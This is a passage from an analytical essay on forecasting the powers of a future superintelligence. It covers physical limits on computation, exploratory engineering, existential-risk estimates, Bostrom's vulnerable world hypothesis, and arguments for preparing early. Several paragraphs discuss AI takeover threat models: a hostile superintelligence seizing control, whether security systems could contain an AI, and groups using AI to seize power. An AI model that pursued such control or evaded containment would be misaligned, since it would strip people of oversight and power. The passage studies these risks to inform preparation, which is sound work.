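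Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that their main remaining dispute was about timing. Vinge kept his comparison with animals, however. When others proposed "horizon" as a better word than "singularity", he answered that people's minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but that this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

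Sandberg complained that the word "unknowable" cut discussion short. Many conversations, he wrote, ended with someone announcing that nothing about the world after the singularity could be predicted, much as religious believers end an inquiry by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson took up the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the future. Vinge did not quite rebuke them, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". He did not say why he singled out a soft takeoff. Presumably people would then have time to use what they had worked out. In a hard takeoff there would be no time for new analysis, so people could rely only on forecasts that already existed.

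Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree. We have some of it if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have grounds to criticise one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another. Predictability also does not always decrease as we look further ahead. You may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but you can be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, technology's eventual limits may be easier to foresee than the next decade's inventions.

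### What the laws of physics rule out

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, shows that a few constants of nature are enough to set limits on machines that nobody has designed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change to a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer cannot exceed about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly. If quantum mechanics is right, the bound holds even for designs that no human could understand.

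A bound that high is of little use to a planner, because real machines fall far below it. Tighter limits require some assumption about how the machines work. One starting point is the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least k_BT ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

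Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use this principle to estimate how efficient ordinary silicon chips could become. Storing a bit reliably takes more than the minimum energy, so they assume that each transistor switch uses 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They also assume that one operation on 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 switches. Multiplying these ranges gives 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. After adding the energy lost in wires and through leakage, they estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

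Suppose a superintelligence runs in a data centre with a gigawatt of power, or 10⁹ joules a second, and all of it goes into arithmetic.

- With 2023 chips, the data centre performs about 2.4 × 10²² operations a second.
- With the best possible chips of the same kind, it performs about 4.7 × 10²⁴.
- To reach 10,000 times the first figure, it needs the best possible chips and 50 times as much power. That is 50 gigawatts, about as much electricity as France uses on average.

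A forecaster who knows nothing about the AI's inventions can conclude that a 10,000-fold rise in its computing power would require either a large new supply of electricity, which people would probably notice, or a different kind of hardware.

The ceiling still leaves room for a great deal of thinking. A common rough guess is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a human brain, though this could be wrong by a factor of a thousand either way. On that guess, the one-gigawatt data centre could do the work of about 24 million brains with 2023 chips, and nearly five billion at the ceiling. The ceiling also limits only the number of operations, and a better program can get the same result with far fewer.

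The speed of light also constrains a fast mind. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A signal takes at least 67 thousandths of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind thinking a million times faster than a person. Such a mind could have parts on several continents, but they would have to work separately and wait a long time for each other's messages.

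#### When limits turn out to be wrong

A limit can fail if any of its premises is wrong. Lloyd recounts that in the 1950s von Neumann supposed every logical operation in a computer must give off at least k_BT ln 2 of heat. But Landauer found that only operations that lose information must do so, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible operations alone. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their analysis because such chips would require a substantial redesign of today's hardware. That is a reasonable assumption for human engineers over the next decade but a risky one for a superintelligence, which might do such a redesign well.

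The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a more famous mistake of this sort. In 1862 he calculated from the energy sources then known that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for as long as 500 million years. It has done so for about 4.5 billion years, because it runs on nuclear fusion. Kelvin had allowed for unknown sources of energy, but many people who used his result forgot that condition. His limit held only if the list of known energy sources was complete, whereas the light-speed limit is more secure because it follows from the structure of a theory that has passed many tests.

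People can also overlook a limit for decades even when they have the theory it follows from. Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, gave the example of the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as encouragement to look for more limits. It is also a warning, because new possibilities can go unnoticed in a known theory for just as long.

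### Hard problems and chaos

Computer science also sets limits. Nielsen mentioned a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which you have to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no conventional algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Vinge, who had once suggested that superhuman minds might attain any goal that people could state and objectively measure, agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

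A simpler argument rules out exhaustive search. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe, treated as one computer, could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. That is far too few to check each of the roughly 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, so a superintelligence looking for useful proteins will have to exploit patterns and will probably miss some good ones.

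Neither result shows that a superintelligence would fail at anything people care about. Finding a useful protein does not require finding the best one, and natural selection found many without an exhaustive search. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern worst cases and exact answers. Perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, is provably as hard as Succinct Circuit Value, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many other presumed limits remain unproved, including that P does not equal NP.

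Chaos limits prediction more directly. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Sotala quotes a thought experiment from Kahneman and Klein in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Even a superintelligence in 1870 could not have forecast those births.

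A superintelligence might not need to predict chaotic systems far in advance. A sailor can reach port without predicting every gust, by watching the wind and correcting course. A superintelligence could likewise act on short forecasts of markets or governments and revise its plans as it goes. Chaos therefore makes centuries-long schemes less credible, but it does little to limit an agent that can watch and respond quickly.

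People can also adapt after a surprise if they have time. Sotala reports that Tetlock had no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, but did have evidence that they could forecast the answers to the kind of question that came next, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. Forecasting the consequences of such an event is still foresight, since they are much of what makes it important. A hard takeoff would leave much less time to make such forecasts.

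### Exploratory engineering

Limits rule out some possibilities without identifying most of the rest. The engineer Eric Drexler has a method for identifying some of what remains possible, which he calls exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" instead of predicting what people will do. An engineer designs a system that nobody can yet build, leaves wide safety margins, and uses established physics to check that it would work.

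Drexler's favourite example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who by 1903 had worked out that rockets could reach space. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains, Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass at the start and m₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. The starting mass must therefore be e^(9.4/4.5), or about 8, times the final mass. That leaves one-eighth of the starting mass for the tanks, engines and cargo, and the rest must be propellant. This is difficult but not absurd, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier.

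Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build a rocket's engines, tanks or guidance system, according to the website Fourmilab's review of one of Drexler's books. Engineers could still estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be. Long before anyone could build a multistage rocket, those who studied the matter were confident that one could reach orbit, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). The first satellite reached orbit in 1957.

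#### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler applied the method to manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992). He analysed machines that would work in a vacuum and build products a few atoms at a time, placing reactive fragments of molecules with a precision finer than a nanometre. According to the Foresight Institute, which promotes such research, he concluded that this could lead to a desktop factory that cheaply makes complex objects, such as a laptop with a billion processors. In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop this technology quickly. If he was right, people have already foreseen at least one of the powers a hard takeoff might bring.

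Scientists have disputed whether it would work. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the mechanical fingers needed to move atoms would be too fat to fit around them and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble large molecules in a programmed order. Cells do show that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, so they are weaker evidence for a dry factory that makes computers.

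The method also gives no dates. In the late 1990s, MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* estimated that such products were probably "a few decades away". Nearly three decades later, nobody has built a desktop nanofactory. A likely reason, which Bostrom (1997) identified in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, is that the first nanomachines are very hard to make without other nanomachines. A calculation about the finished factory doesn't show how many intermediate tools are needed, or whether a superintelligence would take a week or fifty years to make them.

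Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If one route gets no funding, progress elsewhere will eventually make that route easy or open another. The conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies may be too difficult to develop however long anyone tries. It also doesn't predict the order in which technologies will arrive, which may matter a great deal. For example, the world is much safer if vaccines arrive before engineered viruses than if they arrive after.

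### What the silent sky suggests

If a technological power is possible, another civilisation may already have it. The absence of visible aliens, known as the Fermi paradox, may therefore be evidence about future technology. Bostrom sets out this reasoning in four premises.

1. Where primitive life exists, it has a significant chance of evolving into a civilisation like ours.
2. Within a few hundred years, such a civilisation will probably be able to build von Neumann probes, machines that copy themselves from materials they find.
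3. It can then colonise space cheaply at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant chance that it will.
4. If the colonisation reached us, we would notice.

Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed would take about a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Bostrom cites estimates that it has about 10¹⁰ habitable planets. If life arises easily, the premises imply that we should have seen another civilization by now. We haven't, so either life is rare or at least one premise is false. The false premise could be the one about self-copying probes or the one about interstellar travel, either of which may be harder than it looks.

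The evidence is weak because rare life explains the silence just as well. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that some conspicuous power is possible and a 50% probability that there are no other civilisations in range. If there are others, assume you would have a 90% chance of seeing them if the power is possible and no chance if it isn't. The chance of a silent sky is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% if the power is possible and 100% if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the silence lowers the probability that the power is possible from 20% to 0.11/(0.11 + 0.8), or about 12%.

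The silence is stronger evidence against faster-than-light travel, because colonists from any planet in the visible universe could then reach us. Bostrom estimates that there are about 10²⁰ such planets, ten billion times as many as in our galaxy. The inference is weaker if early colonists would have prevented humans from evolving, since anyone able to ask the question would then probably live on an uncolonised planet. Civilisations may also destroy themselves first, which Vinge thought was a better explanation of the paradox than a singularity. The argument also doesn't apply to a drug, a weapon or a technique of persuasion that nobody could see from another star.

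### Which unknowns these methods reach

Exploratory engineering works best on grade two, where people can name a capability but not the device that will provide it. It can also move a capability from grade three to grade two by revealing a possibility that nobody had taken seriously. In grade one, only the date is unknown, and neither physical limits nor exploratory engineering reveals it.

At grade three, the capability may be fully consistent with known physics, but someone still has to ask the right question. By 1890 Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was 25 years old and allowed waves of any length, yet nobody had proposed using very short ones to look inside the body. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* maintains that scientists could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology forty years before that piece was written. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea of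 arranging individual atoms in a 1959 lecture, but nobody analysed it in detail until Drexler did. Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the announcement of a lecture by Drexler, describes the questions his method can answer as "limited yet illuminating". The method often cannot answer questions about harmful side effects. An exploratory engineer of the 1920s would have approved chlorofluorocarbons because they did everything Midgley wanted from a refrigerant.

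Grade four capabilities are the hardest to foresee because they depend on a fact that people don't know. If that fact is an undiscovered law, as with fission for an engineer in 1890, exploratory engineering cannot find the capability. Secure limits such as the conservation of energy would still apply, but an estimate like Kelvin's would mislead. If the fact could be derived from known laws by a very long calculation, as with the shape and function of a new protein, more computing power could make it possible to find. In a hard takeoff, however, the AI would control much of that computing power and would probably get the result first.

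## The view that unforeseeable powers are a reason to act now

Some inventions depend on facts that nobody knows yet, and in a hard takeoff an AI would probably find those facts first. One response is to treat this ignorance as a reason to prepare now. Another is to wait, since people can hardly prepare for something they cannot describe. Three independent arguments support preparing: an extrapolation from the dangers people have already discovered, a comparison of invention to a gamble, and a point about how long preparation takes.

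### Newer dangers look larger than old ones

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that a human-made danger nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 1 in 1,000 in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015).

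| Danger, over the next hundred years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 770,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engineered pandemic or synthetic biology | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | between 0 and 1 in 10 |
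| Unforeseen or unknown | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |

The categories in the two lists match only roughly. Ord also gives 1 in 50 to a group of "other" human-made dangers. Aird (2020) says in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that this group covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. The 1 in 30 covers whatever remains after all of those.

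Ord's figure for unknown risk is about 33 times Pamlin and Armstrong's, but both rank it high. Ord puts it level with engineered pandemics and below only AI. Pamlin and Armstrong put it at least ten times higher than any other risk they estimated, except possibly AI.

The argument from extrapolation starts from Ord's ranking of dangers. People have always lived with asteroids and volcanoes, and he rates them low. Nuclear weapons and most global warming arrived in the twentieth century, and he rates them higher. He rates engineered pandemics and AI highest, and both depend on technology that was still immature when he wrote. If each wave of technology brings greater dangers than the last, the greatest may come from technology that nobody has thought of yet. A hard takeoff would bring those dangers sooner.

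Existing technology can also have unknown dangers. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until 1982 and 1983. More research might uncover other dangers of this kind, but it would do less to reveal the dangers of technologies that do not exist yet, which a hard takeoff would multiply.

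#### Whether the pattern is real

The low figures for natural dangers are the best supported, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be about 37%. Ord concludes that the true risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

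Baum (2022) finds flaws in this reasoning in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* and argues that natural risks may be significantly larger than earlier analyses suggested. Humanity's past survival is also better evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of collapse. Early humans had no power grids or global food trade to lose, so their survival is weak evidence of how well a modern civilisation would cope with a huge eruption.

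New technologies have no such record, and this may explain much of the pattern. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Arden Koehler asked Ord whether he gave high estimates to some dangers partly because they were unprecedented. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected. He said that a long record can confirm that a risk is low, and that without one the uncertainty remains. He added that new evidence could most change the high estimates for uncertain risks. If people tend to overestimate any unfamiliar danger and lower their estimates as they learn, the apparent trend is an effect of ignorance and gives no reason to expect greater dangers in the future.

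Ranking the estimates adds a further bias, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. When someone makes many rough estimates, the largest tend to be those with the largest upward errors. The effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a typical danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing catastrophe, that true risks usually lie within a factor of 10 of that, and that estimates are usually within a factor of 100 of the truth. If a researcher estimates one danger at 1 in 30, then on standard assumptions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) the true risk is as likely to be below 1 in 20,000 as above it. If estimates were usually within a factor of two of the truth, that midpoint would be about 1 in 60.

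But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should average over all the possible values rather than use the midpoint, and the few very high values raise that average to about 1 in 2,400. So the correction in this example is large, but the remaining risk is still more than 40 times that of the typical danger.

Ord rejects the idea that a newly proposed danger should start with a tiny probability until someone proves otherwise. He thinks a sceptical starting point can serve a social purpose in science, such as limiting false alarms, but that people should aim for a realistic estimate. Koehler replied that this could lead to unlimited worry, because people are most uncertain about what they have not thought of. Ord largely agreed, and said he would be much less worried about AI without specific arguments, such as the comparison with how human intelligence gave people control over other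 species. Nobody can offer such an argument for an unknown danger, so the case for worrying about one depends entirely on induction from dangers that people discovered late, such as those that experts in 1930 would have left off a list of dangers.

This makes any exact figure hard to defend. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had less to say about why his figure was not higher than about why it was not lower, though he thought people would probably get better at managing risks within the century. He also wrote that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Aird thought even that was too confident, and suspected that estimates could still be wrong by several orders of magnitude after years of study. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments.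 If that is true of AI, which has a large literature, it is surely true of dangers that nobody has identified. The induction still supports the weaker conclusion that a list of known dangers is probably incomplete and that the total risk is higher than their sum.

#### Whether known categories cover the ground

Robert Wiblin raised a different doubt in the same interview. Ord's list already includes AI from computing, pandemics from the life sciences, and nuclear weapons from physics, so Wiblin asked what was left. Koehler suggested "killer philosophy", and Wiblin wondered whether it might be some terrible idea.

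A broad category can contain an unforeseen danger without helping anyone foresee it. A planner in 1890 could have correctly listed "physics" as a possible source of new weapons, but could not have prepared for an atomic bomb. Categories help most when one defence works against everything in them. A hospital that can isolate patients with an unfamiliar infection does not need to know in advance which germ will arrive. The objection therefore has some force for pandemics, since preparing for known germs also helps against unknown ones, but much less for physics, where no general defence exists against whatever laboratories might discover.

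#### Whether AI matters more than its inventions

Another objection is that unknown dangers, though real, matter less than superintelligence itself. People control their future largely because they are the most intelligent species, and a superintelligence could take that control away. Few other inventions would change who is in charge. A hostile superintelligence would leave people little chance to worry about its later inventions, while a friendly one might protect people from those inventions better than they could protect themselves.

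The objection is strongest if one superintelligence quickly gains complete control. It is weaker if several systems coexist, or if people get dangerous inventions from an AI that is good at research but far from able to run the world. Unforeseen powers also affect how likely an AI is to take control. Anyone judging whether a security system could contain an AI has to allow for methods the designers never considered. In a hard takeoff, the estimate of AI risk already includes part of the unknown risk, so adding the two figures in full would count that part twice.

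#### From a large risk to a reason to act

A high estimate of unknown risk may not make action more urgent. In a simple model that Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues, every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r, and people can reduce the risk only in their own century. If each century survived counts as one unit of value, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r, which is 99 centuries if r is 1% but only one if r is 50%. Removing all of this century's risk raises the expected value to 1/r, which is 100 centuries in the first case and two in the second. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they would save.

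Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing that risk. This is awkward for anyone who expects technology to keep producing unforeseen dangers, because people who survive this century's dangers will soon face the next century's.

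Two changes to the model restore the case for action. One is to assume that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will later fall, so that surviving now opens up a very long future. The other is to consider actions that reduce risk in every century. Halving a permanent risk of 1% per century raises the expected lifespan from 100 centuries to 200, whereas halving a risk of 50% raises it only from two to four. Better institutions for handling new technology might have a lasting effect, while a defence against one particular weapon probably would not. The model also leaves out the ordinary interest that people alive today have in not dying in a catastrophe, which grows with the risk whatever happens in later centuries.

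### Invention as drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black ones, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

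Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

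Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But few physicists would have stopped publishing without being told why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. No one could have ruled out this version of history before studying the physics, and by the time physicists knew enough to tell, the dangerous discovery would already have been made.

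The hypothesis itself is more exact than the metaphor. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
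- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can build, but it could also be a military technology that gives an advantage to whichever side strikes first, or a profitable process with terrible side effects that governments struggle to regulate.

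Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance, up to constant surveillance of everyone. Critics often read him as simply recommending these measures, but a comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he considers the case for them only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of these measures.

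The case for acting early rests on Nick Bostrom's point that, in some scenarios, protection would need to exist before the invention does. If anyone can use a weapon on the day its recipe appears, a government that starts planning that day is too late. This argument doesn't require predicting the invention. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can worry about drawing one without knowing what it will be.

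#### How the risk adds up

Small risks accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that people make 100 major inventions and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After about 690 inventions it reaches 50%. Nobody would notice a 0.1% risk in a single invention, and a society that approved inventions separately could reasonably judge each one safe enough.

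Nobody knows the true chance of drawing a black ball on each draw. *A toy model for technological existential risk* combines Bostrom's urn with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and concludes that the absence of a devastating invention so far gives little reassurance about the future. The simplest version of the rule assumes that every possible frequency of black balls is equally likely at the start. After n harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is then m/(n + m + 1). If people have made 1,000 harmless inventions and will make another 1,000 inventions, the chance is about 50%.

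The essay admits that the model may be too naive, with good reason. The same rule would have given the first invention a 50% chance of being a black ball, and hardly anyone would have thought that about a stone axe. A more sensible starting assumption gives a much lower estimate. But the model could also underestimate the risk. Later inventions may be more dangerous than earlier ones because they release more energy or spread more easily, so a thousand safe draws from the age of hand tools are weak evidence about draws from the age of synthetic biology.

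Inventions may also affect one another. A beneficial one, such as a vaccine, can reduce the harm done by a later invention with mixed effects, so the order of inventions matters as well as their number.

#### What speed changes

A hard takeoff would fit many more draws into the same number of years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is for a century. If AI did 500 years' worth of inventing in that century, and each hundred years' worth of ordinary invention carried a 1 in 30 risk, the total risk would be 1 − (29/30)⁵, or about 16%. This too is only an illustration, since Ord's figure already allows for some chance that AI will speed up research.

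Making the same inventions faster does not change the total risk, but it means people have to deal with more dangers at once. In the earlier example, 100 inventions carry a combined risk of 9.5% whether they arrive over a hundred years or over ten.

Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when a dangerous capability appears and closes when a protective technology makes the harm practical to prevent. Suppose that ten of the 100 inventions are grey balls, each of which takes five years to defend against. If the inventions arrive over a century, a new vulnerability opens every ten years, so one is open half the time. If they arrive over a decade, a new one opens every year, and after the first five years an average of five are open at once.

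The pace matters if the same people have to deal with all the dangers. Suppose a country has enough experts to handle two dangers at a time, and dangers appear at random. Three or more would be unresolved about 1% of the time at the slow pace, and about 88% of the time at the fast pace once the backlog has built up. Dangers can also combine, as when an attack on communications makes it harder to fight an epidemic, and ten times as many unresolved dangers means about a hundred times as many possible pairs. Each invention then no longer carries its own fixed risk, and the total risk probably does rise with speed.

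All of this depends on defences still taking five years. If AI speeds up defence as much as invention, each danger stays open for six months, and the average number of open dangers goes back to one half. That could happen with software flaws, because an AI that finds a flaw can often write the repair. It is less likely with vaccines, which people must test, manufacture and distribute, or with treaties, which legislatures must approve. The urn therefore gives the strongest reason to prepare early where defence depends on people and physical goods.

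### Leaving the problem to later AI

A superintelligence that can invent so quickly could presumably invent defences too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets out and then answers the objection that the only problem to work on now is alignment, which means making AI do what people intend or value. According to this objection, a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, and the other challenges will no longer matter. If the superintelligence is aligned, people can ask it to solve those challenges.

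MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection for some problems. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than people can, more money for manual searches today will help only patients who need a drug before then, because later AI would find the same drugs. The objection also applies particularly well to unforeseen dangers, since an aligned superintelligence would know what they were.

They worry about what could go wrong before that help arrives, or what no later help could fix. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. This would bring a rapid series of what they call grand challenges, which are decisions that strongly affect how well the future goes and are hard to reverse. They list many, from new weapons to the rights of digital minds, but say the list omits technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most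 of them".

People who hold this view consider new concepts even harder to predict than new devices. No one fully understands quantum gravity, consciousness or ethics, and a breakthrough in one of these could change how people think about every other challenge. For example, if people learned that some computer programs can suffer, they would see a plan to run billions of them as workers very differently. An unforeseen discovery can thus reveal a problem where nobody thought a decision was needed.

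#### Challenges that come first

Some challenges will arrive before any AI can manage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group using AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or a company. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since an AI has an easier task when powerful people are helping it.

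New weapons could follow the same pattern. An AI might be able to design a pathogen a year before any AI or other system could organise a defence, and people would have to survive that year with whatever they had already prepared. Governments could postpone some other challenges. They could agree, for instance, that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until they have had time to consult a superintelligence about how to share those systems.

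#### Windows that close and work that takes years

Other opportunities are temporary. Countries are now forming norms on autonomous weapons that may affect how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. They point out that the last significant one stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a rule written for today's space industry might still apply when AI has made that industry thousands of times larger.

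Treaties take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed this up much if the delay comes from ministers and parliaments. Political terms last years, and finding a new chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in charge when a takeoff begins will probably be in charge throughout. They will also have to rely largely on what they already understand. American officials had thirteen days to deliberate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part, thought that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

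Preparing now does not require anyone to foresee a particular invention. A voter who expects surprises during the next presidential term has a reason to choose a president with good judgement, even without knowing what they will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in general, partly because these also help with challenges nobody has imagined.

#### Bargains behind a veil of ignorance

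Fair agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rivals are racing towards superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of gaining control of everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

This preference depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional percentage point is worth less than the last. If value is the square root of the share, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of winning everything is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The rival with an 80% chance of winning also gains from a deal, because a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and its gamble is worth 0.8. Once that rival has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share. A rival that valued every percentage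 point equally would be indifferent between the deal and the gamble even before the outcome was known.

By the same calculation, such a bargain is weak, because the winner will be tempted to break it just when nobody can enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such commitments are very hard to make credible, though they suggest that AI could help. Each side may also overestimate its own chances. If both think they have an 80% chance of winning, each may demand more than the other will accept. Unforeseen powers make a bargain harder to strike, because neither side can describe everything it is promising to share or not to use.

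#### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation can wait. They expect nanotechnology, and technology for reshaping what people want, to arrive late in a period of rapid invention, and see limited value in preparing for them today. They would still like a few people to become experts, since these technologies could affect other problems. They say much of the preparation they do recommend would take few resources, so people would lose little if no intelligence explosion happened. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door.

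The concession about nanotechnology applies even more strongly to capabilities that nobody can name. If it makes sense to leave a technology to later AI even when people already have detailed designs for it, they can hardly do more now about one that nobody can describe. So the argument from timing supports getting trustworthy people, working institutions and agreements in place before unforeseen powers arrive, rather than researching particular ones.

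If AI took five years to go from human level to superintelligence, people would spend those years with systems that could create new dangers but not yet manage them, and would face many challenges before superintelligence arrived. If it took five days, there would be little time for anyone to misuse an intermediate system, which strengthens the case for concentrating on alignment. But five days would also be too short to negotiate a treaty or replace a reckless leader, so any preparation that depends on people would have to be complete before the takeoff began.

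## The view that effects nobody can foresee give no guidance

Preparing early means acting for the sake of a future that will contain things nobody has thought of. Some philosophers doubt that such a future can give anyone a reason to choose one plan over another. They begin with the standard method for choosing under uncertainty.

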